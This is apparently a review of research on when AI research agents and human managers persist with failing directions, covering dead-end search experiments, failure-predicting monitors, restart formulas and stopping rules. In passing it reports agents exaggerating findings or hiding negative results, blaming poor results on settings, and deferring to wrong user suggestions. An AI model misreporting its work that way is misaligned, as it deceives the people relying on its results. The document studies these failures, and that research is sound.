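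Xiao and Yu also tested whether ownership affects switching by giving agents a written summary of the dead-end work, described either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They found no statistically reliable difference for any model, although Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was described as someone else's, the opposite of what self-justification predicts. For three models the rates were identical, apparently because every run switched under both descriptions, so the test could not show whether ownership affected them.

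In an exploratory test, the agents did the dead-end work themselves. The researchers rigged the first five searches to favour the dead-end path, then let the search tool work normally. Many runs ended before the agent made a normal search, including 175 of the 200 with Qwen3-Next, but 24 of the other 25 switched paths. Across the models, 49 to 99 percent of the runs that reached a normal search switched. Those runs may have been unusual, but nothing in this test suggests that agents are less likely to abandon a path when they have done the work themselves.

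### First evidence and wrong suggestions

An agent can also commit to a direction before it has invested any work in it. Xiao and Yu tested this with worlds whose documents disagreed about the answer. The agent's first search always returned the same three documents, but the one supporting a wrong answer came either before or after the one supporting the right answer. In another set of worlds, the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

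The table shows the effects in percentage points. It omits Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing or the comparison had not been run for it.

| Model | Drop in switching due to dead-end content | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 34.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 21.2 |
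| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 26.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 16.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 45.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 33.0 | 43.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 |

A model that shows one of the three effects strongly may show another weakly, so the models do not seem to differ simply in general stubbornness. MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected by dead-end work but the most affected by the order of the evidence. The two GPT-5.6 models switched almost as often after dead ends as without them, but lost over 40 points of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer.

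The order of the documents mattered much less when the agent didn't have to search. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, Xiao and Yu detected an effect of order in only one of ten models. The two setups also differed in other ways, because a searching agent had only three actions and first saw short extracts. But real research is closer to the search setup, because an agent has to decide what is worth reading.

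Wrong suggestions misled the three models in different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches turned up evidence for the right answer in 76 percent of runs without a suggestion, but in only 20.5 percent with a wrong one. The share of its queries containing the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 percent, so it was checking the suggestion by searching for more about it. Qwen3-Next's searches usually returned the opposing evidence, but it opened that evidence less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the evidence, but in 45 percent of the runs where it did, it seems to have given the suggested answer anyway.

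An agent on the battery project could fail in the same way. If the team asked it to check whether moisture causes the cracking, it might search for moisture and cracking, find plenty about both and never come across cooling rates.

Xiao and Yu told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. After a wrong suggestion, the instruction raised accuracy by 40 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 for Luna, but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing evidence.

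When the agents stated a first hypothesis of their own instead, their accuracy changed little. Only GLM-5 showed a statistically reliable change, which was an improvement. This again gives no sign that models defend ideas because they came up with them. However, the agents knew nothing about these fictional worlds, so they may have had little confidence in their first guesses.

### One model in the executive's chair

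Barkett and colleagues tested responsibility more directly by giving Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model had to allocate $20 million after an earlier funding choice made either by itself or by a predecessor. When the division funded first had declined, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the earlier choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. When that division had recovered, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million.

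Unlike Staw's students, o4-mini favored whichever division was doing well, and it gave slightly less money to a failing division when it was responsible for the earlier decision. This may reflect what the model learned from textbooks about how a sensible executive should act in Staw's famous experiment, rather than a general resistance to escalation. The model also followed the evidence much less closely when it acted as an adviser.

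In another study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. When the prompt described them as peers who would decide together, they escalated in 99.2 percent of 251 trials. When it described one as a vice-president with sole authority and the other as an adviser, they escalated in 46.2 percent of 249 trials. If this holds up, adding a second agent to discuss a decision could make escalation more likely. The peers may have agreed with whichever proposal came first, which would be sycophancy between models more than attachment to a past investment.

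The figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Barkett and colleagues report that the pairs gave one division 48.7 percent of the money on average. But they list averages of 46.2 percent for the vice-president condition and 99.2 percent for the peers, which would give an overall average of about 73 percent. Those two averages are also the same as the escalation rates, so one set of numbers may have replaced the other by mistake. The paper's summary highlights the result for peers, but part of its discussion counts this study among those in which the model behaved rationally.

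The last study asked the model to play a finance executive who had championed a division for over two decades. The division was in decline, and the executive's stock options depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget. In 97.45 percent of trials, it gave that division at least 60 percent.

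This prompt had no neutral version for comparison, so no one can tell which detail mattered, or whether the model would have split the money evenly without those details. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, as the officials behind Concorde may have had. The model may have been following the prompt by predicting what such a person would do.

These prompts show that changing the role in a story can change a model's choice. They don't show how an agent responds to its own failed work, because the model only read about investments and never carried out a project. They also cover only a single model from April 2025. The practical risk for agent designers is that a prompt casting the agent as the champion of a hypothesis may lead it to act as one.

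### Similar behaviour, different causes

Self-justification may not explain why an agent revises a doomed paper for four days, even though the agent looks much like a manager who keeps funding a doomed product. If it did, the agent would persist more with its own work than with someone else's. Xiao and Yu detected no such difference, and Barkett and colleagues found a small one in the opposite direction.

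Self-justification also explains the shadow evaluations poorly. Both agents began with ambitious claims and gave them up when experiments contradicted them, though each kept working on the same paper. The personas agent even ran a comparison that overturned its paper's main claim. Someone protecting a reputation would have good reason to avoid that experiment.

Fei and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this picture, because in 78.1 percent of their runs the agent exaggerated findings or hid negative results. This behavior would suggest that a person wanted to look successful, but an agent could also be imitating published papers, which usually report positive findings. The labels describe only what the reports contained, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

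Loss framing may also make agents persist, but researchers have hardly tested this. They could change only the stated cost of the work in an agent's record, for example from $5 to $5,000. If agents persisted more when the stated cost was higher, that would suggest something like a human sunk-cost effect, whereas persistence that depended only on the rest of the record would suggest that its text influences them.

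That influence has the best experimental support. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when their context contains errors, and Xiao and Yu's agents searched for the names and paths they had just seen. Each step produces more text about the current direction, which makes the agent more likely to continue in it. This can happen even if the agent has no memory of choosing the direction and no wish to have been right.

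Agents may also stay with a direction because they don't look for alternatives. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, players chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. People picked the same potion as in the previous round 54 percent of the time, and most of the models did so more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it, and then did much worse on a surprise test of all the potions.

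The game was simple and tested 2025 models, one of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, explored about as much as people did. Repeating a success is different from persisting in a failure, but the game shows that a model can keep making the same choice without having lost anything. An agent that rarely generates alternatives may continue with a failing direction because it has nothing to compare that direction with.

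These causes affect people too. People look for evidence that fits what they already believe, and a grant can require a final report just as the shadow evaluations required a paper. Experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that people can persist with a choice simply because they agree with it. Human and machine persistence may therefore be most similar when pride plays little part and the person or agent still treats the first idea as the best one available.

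Replacing the manager of a failing project may help, because a new manager who did not choose the project has less need to defend it. If ownership makes no difference to an agent, replacing the agent will not help as long as its successor reads the same notes. For example, if an agent had spent three weeks writing up evidence for moisture, a second agent that inherited those notes would probably continue in the same direction.

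## Deciding whether to continue, restart or stop

Restarting a project that is probably failing means dropping the current attempt and spending the remaining budget on a new one. This helps only if the new attempt can succeed with that budget. The battery team still has time in week three to make new samples and test cooling, but not in the last week of its funding. By then, even proof that moisture is the wrong explanation would not help the team find the right one.

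### What an alarm is worth

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, put this into a formula. Suppose a monitor, which could be a person or a program, looks at each project partway through and sounds an alarm if the project seems to be failing. Projects with an alarm restart, and the others continue. The result depends on four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that a project succeeds if it continues.
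- *p* is the chance that a restart succeeds with the remaining budget.
- *τ* is the share of projects heading for failure that get an alarm.
- *φ* is the share of projects heading for success that get an alarm anyway.

Out of all projects, a share (1 − *q*)*τ* would have failed and get an alarm. Restarting them raises their chance of success from zero to *p*, which adds (1 − *q*)*τp* to the success rate. Another share, *qφ*, would have succeeded but also get an alarm. Restarting them lowers their chance of success from 1 to *p*, which costs *qφ*(1 − *p*). Nothing changes for the other projects, so the total change in the success rate is

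*G* = (1 − *q*)*τp* − *qφ*(1 − *p*)

Of 100 projects with *q* = 0.2, *τ* = 0.7 and *φ* = 0.2, the alarm flags 56 of the 80 that would fail and 4 of the 20 that would succeed. If *p* = 0.3, restarting all 60 produces 18 successes but loses the 4 that would have succeeded anyway, so the alarm raises the success rate by 14 percentage points. Late in the project, *p* may be only 0.04. The 60 restarts then produce an average of 2.4 successes and lose the same 4, so the alarm lowers the success rate by 1.6 points.

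The alarm breaks even when the 60 restarts produce 4 successes, so *p* = 4/60, or about 0.067. A project with an alarm would have had the same chance of succeeding if left alone. Restarting therefore makes sense only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed than the old one, and even a project that is 90 percent likely to fail may be the better choice.

A team could also ignore the monitor and restart everything, which changes the success rate by *p* − *q*. The table compares the two policies with never restarting, in percentage points.

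| Chance that a restart succeeds (*p*) | Restart after an alarm | Always restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −1.6 | −16 |
| 0.067 | 0 | −13.3 |
| 0.3 | +14 | +10 |
| 0.4 | +20 | +20 |
| 0.6 | +32 | +40 |

Following the alarm is the best policy only when *p* is between 0.067 and 0.4. If *p* is lower, the team should ignore the alarm. If *p* is higher, the team should restart even the 40 projects without an alarm, because only 16 of them would succeed if continued.

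The monitor's accuracy alone doesn't show whether acting on its alarms will help, because that also depends on how often restarts succeed. In one of Jain and Vedam's examples, half of all projects would succeed without intervention, and the monitor is right about 90 percent of them. Acting on its alarms lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if restarts never succeed and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80 percent of the time.

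Even a perfect monitor, which would catch every failure and never sound a false alarm, would add only (1 − *q*)*p*. In the example with 100 projects, that is 24 points when *p* = 0.3 but only 3.2 points when *p* = 0.04, so detecting failure more accurately helps little late in a project. The formula counts only successes, so it leaves out the money an alarm can save by ending a hopeless project.

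### When the second attempt depends on the first

The formula assumes that a restart returns to the original starting point, that monitoring uses none of the budget, and that the new attempt is independent of the old one. Independence means that *p* is the same whether or not the alarm sounded and whether or not the old attempt would have succeeded. That assumption is reasonable for repeated attempts at a single task. It fails when someone pools tasks of different difficulty, because the projects with alarms are mostly the hard ones, and restarting them doesn't make them easier.

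In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor coding agents and stop attempts that seemed likely to fail. Each stopped task then got a new attempt with a fresh budget. For the agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, at the most aggressive setting used for restarts, their figures imply that the monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 attempts, of which about 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded.

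Restarting from scratch solved 20 percent of the tasks that would otherwise have failed and 72 percent of those that would otherwise have succeeded. For every 100 tasks, restarts rescued about 4.6 failures and lost about 4.4 successes, so the overall success rate rose only from 66.6 to 66.8 percent. If restarts had succeeded as often as ordinary attempts, the gain would have been about 10 points.

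Restarts worked better when the new agent could inspect and reuse the old agent's code edits, which raised the success rate to 71.8 percent. More than half of the improvement over starting from scratch came from false alarms, in which the old agent was stopped while its work was going well and the new agent usually finished it. But these restarts had a larger budget than the formula allows. Total token use was 44 percent higher than with no monitor, compared with 18 percent for restarts from scratch.

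A monitor can also be good at recognizing hard tasks without being good at recognizing bad attempts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to estimate its chance of success at every step of simulated household tasks. The trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones at the same task, which is the distinction that matters when deciding whether to restart.

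Research directions can depend on each other in a more helpful way, because they are often rival explanations. Suppose the battery team gives moisture a 40 percent chance, cooling 30 percent and everything else 30 percent, and has time to confirm whichever explanation it pursues if that explanation is right. Cooling's chance rises to 50 percent if moisture is wrong, but switching to cooling is certain to fail if moisture is right. With the same alarm as before (*τ* = 0.7, *φ* = 0.2), switching after an alarm raises the chance of success by 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The formula with a constant *p* of 0.3 would give only 7 points.

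### A cutoff that helped one model and hurt another

Jain and Vedam also collected 194 runs in which AI agents tried to fix 19 bugs in SymPy, an open-source mathematics library. In the first 70 runs, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempted seven bugs five times, with a limit of 30 calls to the model per attempt. From these records, they calculated what would have happened if they had stopped every unfinished attempt after 16 calls and used the remaining 14 for a new attempt.

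Restarting at call 16 would have raised Luna's success rate from 82.9 to 85.1 percent but lowered DeepSeek's from 68.6 to 26.3 percent. When Luna fixed a bug, it usually did so within a dozen calls, so an attempt still running at call 16 was probably stuck, and the remaining 14 calls were enough for another. DeepSeek's successful attempts averaged more than 19 calls on six of the seven bugs, so the cutoff would have ended many attempts that were about to succeed and left too few calls to replace them.

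Even Luna's small gain came from a single attempt. On one bug, four of Luna's attempts succeeded within nine calls and the fifth never did, so replacing the fifth looked worthwhile. The gain did not recur on 12 new bugs. Luna fixed seven of them on every attempt within 15 calls, so the cutoff could not improve those results. On the other five, which the researchers had chosen mainly for difficulty, Luna's only success in 25 attempts came at call 23, and the cutoff would have prevented it.

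A monitor that always predicted failure would have been right about 24 of those 25 attempts. Even a perfect alarm at call 16 would have gained nothing in these data, because Luna never fixed any of the five bugs within 14 calls.

Other ways of rescuing failed attempts did no better. On four bugs that Luna had never fixed in 30 calls, raising the limit to 60 gave one success in 20 attempts, and it came at call 17, within the original limit. When an agent's commands repeatedly failed to parse, Jain and Vedam gave it a new conversation but kept its files. None of the 20 attempts with this change succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57 percent. They also merged pairs of failed fixes into 19 new candidates, none of which worked.

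All the bugs came from one software library, and the cutoff results were calculated from recorded runs, with only five attempts per model and bug. Even so, the 42-point loss is large enough to be convincing evidence that a step limit needs to be based on the completion times of the model or team that will use it.

### Giving up too early

False alarms are most likely when the evidence is weak, as it often is early in a project. Suppose a direction has a 40 percent chance of being right, and wrong directions always fail their first test. If the test also fails 60 percent of right directions, then 84 of every 100 directions fail, and 24 of those 84, or about 29 percent, are right. Switching after a failure is justified only if the alternative has a better chance of success than that. If a stronger test fails only 10 percent of right directions, an alternative with a 7 percent chance is good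 enough. In the shadow evaluations, the agent that rejected six approaches after underpowered tests therefore needed much better alternatives than it may have realized.

One way to prevent this is to require agents to stay with a direction for a minimum period. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried such a rule in Station, a simulated research community in which six AI agents run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. A run lasts 300 rounds, and each agent acts once per round.

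One of two mechanisms added to Station was a supervisor, an AI agent that could not run experiments or suggest research topics. Each of the other agents had to send it a proposal and commit to that direction for at least 60 rounds. The supervisor was instructed to reject almost every request to switch early and to tell the agent to fix its bugs or try another version of the same method.

The second mechanism was periodic reflection. Every 50 rounds, each agent had to review its own work as an outside human expert would, using a prompt drawn at random from a set. One prompt had the agent check both whether it was jumping between directions after a few failed experiments and whether it was stuck on a single futile approach.

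To measure the effect, Du and Chung asked the agents whether an AI system that learned to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. The question came from a published paper, whose results the agents were not given. Du and Chung had divided the paper's main findings into 11 parts. Station recovered 75.8 percent of them with both mechanisms and 57.9 percent with neither, averaged over three runs each. The difference was especially large for findings about changing the system's plans by altering its internal state, because agents had to build on their earlier findings to reach them. The average time on one direction rose from 55.5 to 67 rounds.

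The comparison can't show which mechanism helped, because the researchers removed both together and on only this one task. The supervisor's rule would make projects longer, but the reflections may have improved the choice of experiments. In one case, an agent was studying how the system represents walls and corridors. After a reflection noted that this had little to do with planning, the agent changed course slightly, applying the same method to the movable boxes.

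The task also favoured persistence, since its question came from a paper that had already found an answer. A rule against switching would do more harm when the direction is wrong, and some of Station's directions were poor. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75 percent of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. An agent with such a proposal had to spend at least 60 of its rounds on it.

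Agents can also give up too early on a whole class of ideas. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks as it tried to improve the design of an image-recognition network. It ran about 100 experiments, one at a time, and kept a change only if it beat the best result so far. After a prominent bold idea failed, the agent consistently proposed small changes for several turns, although it was free to try something bold again. It returned to bold ideas only after a person prompted it.

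Some caution after a failure is reasonable, but the failure of one bold idea is weak evidence about a different one. Near the end of the project, a new component improved the network by 0.26 percentage points. The agent's next five experiments were all variations on that component, and all five failed. The agent seems to have known better, because it repeatedly wrote in its notes during this stretch that it needed a fundamentally different approach, but each time it proposed another variation.

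The agent had therefore dropped bold ideas too quickly and kept a stale one too long. Both errors favour familiar ideas, so a rule that only made agents more persistent or only made them quicker to quit would correct one error and worsen the other. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest requiring the agent to try a new mechanism after a set number of experiments, regardless of its estimate of the mechanism's chances. They have not tested this, and their account is a qualitative reading of one run with no human comparison. They attribute most of the agent's general preference for small steps to the rule of keeping only immediate improvements, but attribute its caution after bold failures to the model itself.

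### Accurate judgments that did not help

If people and agents both misjudge when to change course, a separate model could advise them. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested this on an agent that used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to carry out command-line tasks. Jev, a small, cheap decision model, advised the agent after repeated failures, when it seemed to be making no progress, every ten steps, and whenever it tried to finish. Jev could tell the agent to continue, investigate, recover or check its work, or could end the attempt.

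In the main comparison, the agent attempted each of 21 tasks three times with Jev's advice and three times without it. It passed 73 percent of attempts either way, but attempts with Jev cost 19 percent more. In a third condition, the agent received random advice instead, with each option appearing about as often as Jev had chosen it earlier. It passed 71.4 percent of those attempts, at about the same cost as with no advice. Interruptions alone did not raise the cost, so the increase came from the content and timing of Jev's advice.

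Jev's scores were useful for judging whether the work was finished. Given one passing and one failing attempt, Jev scored the passing one higher 78 percent of the time. But its scores were much too low overall. It gave the average finished attempt a 50 percent chance of being complete, when 87 percent of them passed, so it requested many checks of work that was already correct. Even among the attempts it scored lowest, 79 percent passed.

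Jev, one of the advisers in the study, was barely better than chance at predicting which attempts to abandon, and no adviser ever ended one. On one task, all 15 attempts ran until they hit a time or spending limit. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether good advice to quit would help. It shows that a model can rank attempts well and still give poor advice, because deciding whether to quit requires knowing an attempt's actual chance of success. With only 21 tasks, the study also can't rule out a moderate effect on the pass rate in either direction.

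Interruptions can do much more damage than this. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when an agent would fail, and it rated failing runs as riskier than successful ones 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several facts to answer, undoing actions lowered the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 to 38 percent, while one using GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3 percent. All of the harm on these questions came from interrupting, in the first two steps, runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The result is another reason to distrust very early alarms, although these agents were not restarting or abandoning a project.

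### What to estimate before stopping

Anyone thinking of stopping has to estimate the chance that the current attempt will succeed, the chance that the alternative will, and what the remaining resources are worth elsewhere.

Agents are poor judges of whether their work will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from late 2025 to predict whether agents built on the same model would succeed at 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro gave finished work a 77 percent chance of being correct on average, but only 22 percent of it was. When asked during an attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident as the work went on in 97 percent of cases, but its confidence fell by similar amounts in successes and failures. Its doubt would therefore have given a manager very little information about whether to stop a project.

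Newer models may judge themselves better, and research gives agents more room to explain away bad results than programming does. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested agents on AI research problems, describes agents that blamed poor interim results on their settings or too little training time rather than questioning the approach. One wrote that "results will improve as long jobs continue", and its final result was 50 times worse than the baseline.

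The chance that an alternative will succeed is even harder to estimate, because nobody has tried it yet. By Jain and Vedam's method, it would take 42 attempts without a success to conclude that the chance is below 10 percent. Agents that work on many similar tasks can gather such data. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running at least 50 tasks with and without an intervention before adopting it, and counting how many failures it rescues and how many successes it spoils. In a simulation of household tasks, they predicted from their pilot that interruptions would help if the agent failed more than 82 percent of the time without them. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, and the best form of interruption raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

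A lab with one project can't run such a pilot, but it can often put an upper limit on the chance that a restart will succeed. If new samples take six weeks and four weeks remain, the chance of finishing in time is close to zero, however good the new idea is. The lab can also check whether the problem that spoiled the first attempt would spoil the second. For example, a test of cooling that relies on the same doubtful sensor and crack counts might fail for reasons unrelated to cooling.

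The choice between restarting and stopping then depends on what the remaining resources are worth elsewhere. Suppose the battery team has six weeks left and values a confirmed explanation at 30 weeks of work. If moisture has a 10 percent chance of being the explanation, continuing is worth three weeks. If cooling has a 15 percent chance, switching is worth four and a half. Switching is better than continuing, but either would take six weeks that the team could spend on another project. The team should therefore stop unless it can find a reason to give cooling more than a 20 percent chance. More evidence against moisture would help only if it raised cooling's chance above that level.

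## Stopping rules set in advance and reviewers with no stake

The people or agent working on a research direction usually estimate its chances themselves, and they may have believed in it for weeks. To rely less on their estimates, an organization can adopt a stopping rule or give the decision to someone with no stake in the outcome. A stopping rule is a condition, set before anyone knows the results, for ending the work or changing its direction. Experiments support both remedies, but neither works as well as management advice tends to assume. In one pair of experiments, a stopping rule made people more likely to carry on.

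### Decision aids tested on managers

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to get people out of a losing course of action. These included setting minimum targets in advance, making failure less threatening, and telling people that others would judge them on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Minimum targets and accountability for the process both reduced escalation, while accountability for the outcome tended to increase it.

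Two later experiments tried to replicate the result on accountability, and neither found any effect. The first used materials as close as possible to the originals, and the second used a stronger manipulation and more participants. Both tested only accountability, so they are not evidence against minimum targets.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product, and tested five decision aids. Better information made little difference. Asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch didn't help much either, and some ignored the rule they had written. The most effective aid was bringing in a new person for the later decision, followed closely by committing at launch to a predetermined rule.

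Neither aid removed the bias. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports some of the earlier study's figures. All 20 academic experts who looked at the financial information for the later decision withdrew the product. In the control condition, 27 of 41 executives (66 percent) withdrew it. In the other conditions, between 45 and 100 percent of executives kept it.

The failure of self-written stopping rules matters for research because a team or an agent would usually write its own. People may set a lenient threshold for a project they like, or feel free to revise a rule that nobody else imposed.

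These experiments also can't show whether a remedy improves people's judgment or only makes them quicker to quit, because the right answer was always to stop. The poker experiments described earlier included good hands as well as bad ones, and people dropped too many of the good hands that a program had started. A new decision-maker might likewise drop a sound research direction.

### Old beliefs without old responsibility

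A new decision-maker might help because they have nothing to justify, or because they never believed in the project. Biyalogorsky and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 142 participants, about two-thirds of them MBA students and the rest midlevel managers. Their case was about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for trucks.

One group decided on the valve's launch themselves, were promised rapid promotion if it succeeded, and then took charge of it. The other group gave anonymous forecasts to a boss, who made the decision, and they spent the next two years on a different project. Everyone later learned that an unfixable production problem had reduced the valve's market share. Selling the equipment would bring in clearly more than the product was expected to earn, so this task, unlike Staw's, had a correct answer.

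The researchers left out 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose forecasts implied they would have. Of the other 130, 68 (52 percent) kept the product. The best predictor of that choice was how good a person still thought the product's prospects were, and people's earlier optimism influenced that judgment more than it should have.

Part of the distortion lay in how people weighed the evidence. The company's analyst had said that market share accounted for 70 percent of the product's success and market growth for 8 percent. Market share then came in far below the forecast, while growth beat it. Participants tended to give less weight to what had got worse and more to what had improved, though nothing they read justified the change. The battery team would make the same mistake if it decided, after the dry samples cracked, that the dry test had never been very informative.

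Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that old beliefs drive escalation and that involvement in the first decision is not necessary for it. Their evidence about beliefs is strong, but it doesn't show that responsibility is harmless. Their estimates imply that having made the launch decision multiplied the odds of keeping the product by about 2.3 before they controlled for beliefs and by about 2.2 afterwards. With that control, the effect was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less precise.

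A reviewer should be new to the idea as well as to the work. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who merely agree with a choice can persist with it as much as those who made it. A colleague who called moisture a promising explanation in week one is therefore a poor reviewer in week three, even if they have never worked with the chamber.

Personal sympathy may also make a reviewer more lenient. In an experiment by Gunia and colleagues, 54 students wrote about a day in the life of a hiring manager, and half had to take the manager's perspective. They all then took over the manager's job and reviewed an employee he had hired, whose first big project had run late and over budget. Those who had taken the manager's perspective gave the employee more generous pay and holidays, by 0.59 standard deviations. The sample is small, but a lab loses little by not asking a reviewer to imagine how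 the team feels.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion, with qualifications. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested separating the first decision from the later one in a working organization and found conditional support for it. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that changing the decision-maker reduced escalation in commercial lending but did not eliminate it.

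### A stopping rule that kept a product alive

Stopping rules can backfire when a project just misses the threshold. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a version of the valve case. Some had launched the product themselves, and others took over after two years. Half of each group also learned that the product needed a market share of at least 25 percent. The share after two years was 23.75 percent for everyone.

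A second study with 129 students used a worse product. The rule stated that the company should end the project if the share was below 10 percent. The actual share was 9.5 percent. The table shows how many people chose to continue.

| | With a rule, narrowly missed | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| First study, launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| First study, took over later | 68.8% | 35.5% |
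| Second study, launched the product | 65% | 60% |
| Second study, took over later | 56% | 25% |

The rule made little difference to people who had launched the product, but it roughly doubled the share of newcomers who continued, which removed most of the advantage of bringing in someone new. Liang's explanation is that people adopt the threshold as a goal and work harder for a goal that looks close. Students with a rule rated the same results as less bad and the company's objective as easier to reach.

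In the second study, most people broke the rule even though it also specified what to do below the threshold. This counts against the more charitable explanation that a manager could take a company's 25 percent minimum to mean that products with a share near 25 percent are nearly viable.

This seems to conflict with the executives' good results under a predetermined rule, but the executives had committed themselves to the rule at launch, while Liang's newcomers only read about it in the case. Liang also tested only near misses, and a product that missed by a wide margin might not have tempted anyone to continue. People in both experiments were free to disregard the rule, so neither tested a threshold that ends funding automatically.

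### Wording the question

A checkpoint is a planned pause at which someone decides whether to continue, change direction or stop. The wording of the question can affect the answer. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, found that projects were harder to end when they would lapse unless renewed than when they would continue unless stopped, even though people often leave things as they are.

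They adapted Arkes and Blumer's story of the radar-proof plane. The company had spent $5 million of a planned $10 million when a rival brought out a better product. In one version, the budget needed renewal, so the reader could authorize more money or do nothing and let the project end. In the other, the company had already set aside the whole budget, so the reader could stop the project or do nothing and let it continue. Readers rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

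People were more willing to continue when continuing was presented as the action. In the third experiment, with 299 American online workers, average willingness to continue was 49.5 when continuing was the action and 38.9 when stopping was. Across four experiments with 776 people in Hong Kong and the United States, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations, though one experiment's result was not significant on its own. Feldman and Wong argue that bad news makes people want to act, so they favour whichever option looks like action.

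Two of the experiments also included a version that did not specify whether continuing or stopping was the action. In the third experiment, this version's average was 41.8, not significantly different from the average for the version in which stopping was the action. Most readers of the unspecified version thought that ending the project would require action, and they split almost evenly on whether continuing would.

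These results are evidence against the common checkpoint question "Do you approve the next four weeks of moisture experiments?", which offers approval as the only action. A better question would offer a choice between two actions: "Should the team close the moisture work and start making cooling samples, or run four more weeks of moisture experiments?" The studies behind these results didn't test a question of that form, but it avoids making continuation look like the only decisive choice.

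Wording a question to favour stopping adds no information about the project, so it would presumably make people drop good directions as well as bad ones. That is a reason to keep the wording even-handed. A lab should decide separately what happens if nobody answers. It can ask an even-handed question and still withhold further money until it gets a reply.

Every experiment used the same story about a plane and only human participants. A research agent may react differently, or may react mainly to an instruction such as "continue", as may have happened in Xiao and Yu's experiment with dead-end searches.

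### Denver's baggage system

The automated baggage system at Denver International Airport, described in *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000), is a well-documented case of an organization pulling back from a flawed project. The city wanted computer-controlled carts to carry luggage throughout the airport. The system kept failing in tests, and in the spring of 1994 reporters watched it damage bags. The airport could not open without some way of moving luggage, and the delay cost roughly $1 million a day.

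Mayor Wellington Webb, whose administration had signed the contract, brought in Logplan, a German consulting firm, to assess the system. That August the city decided to build a conventional backup that used tugs and carts. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. United Airlines used a much smaller version of the automated system until 2005.

Montealegre and Keil divide the city's retreat into four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the original plan, searching for an alternative, and carrying out an exit. The city redirected the project instead of abandoning it outright, keeping part of the automated system while it built something else.

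In Denver, the same mayor made the new decision, but only after an assessment by Logplan, which knew baggage systems and came from outside the project. The city also had a workable alternative to switch to. A lab that can't take a decision away from its principal investigator could likewise ask an outside specialist for a recommendation.

A single case can't show that the outside assessment caused the change. The city was losing money every day, and everyone could see that the airport was closed. A research direction can fail much less visibly, and a team that is still producing results may never feel that kind of pressure.

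### Writing a rule that an agent cannot edit

The best time to write a stopping rule for an AI-suggested direction is before the first test, when nobody has a result to explain away. Suppose the battery team expects about 10 percent of dry samples to crack if moisture is the cause, and about 50 percent if it isn't. It plans to test 20 dry samples and writes that it will drop the moisture explanation if six or more crack. Under those assumptions, the team has about a 1 percent chance of dropping the explanation if it is correct and about a 2 percent chance of keeping it if it is wrong.

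Exactly six cracked samples are about four times as likely if moisture is not the cause as if it is, so that result would lower an initial 40 percent chance for moisture to 14 percent, even though the team will be tempted to treat it as a near miss. Five cracked samples would have raised the chance to 59 percent. A threshold near the point where results start to count against the hypothesis gives the team a reason to respect it that Liang's students may not have had.

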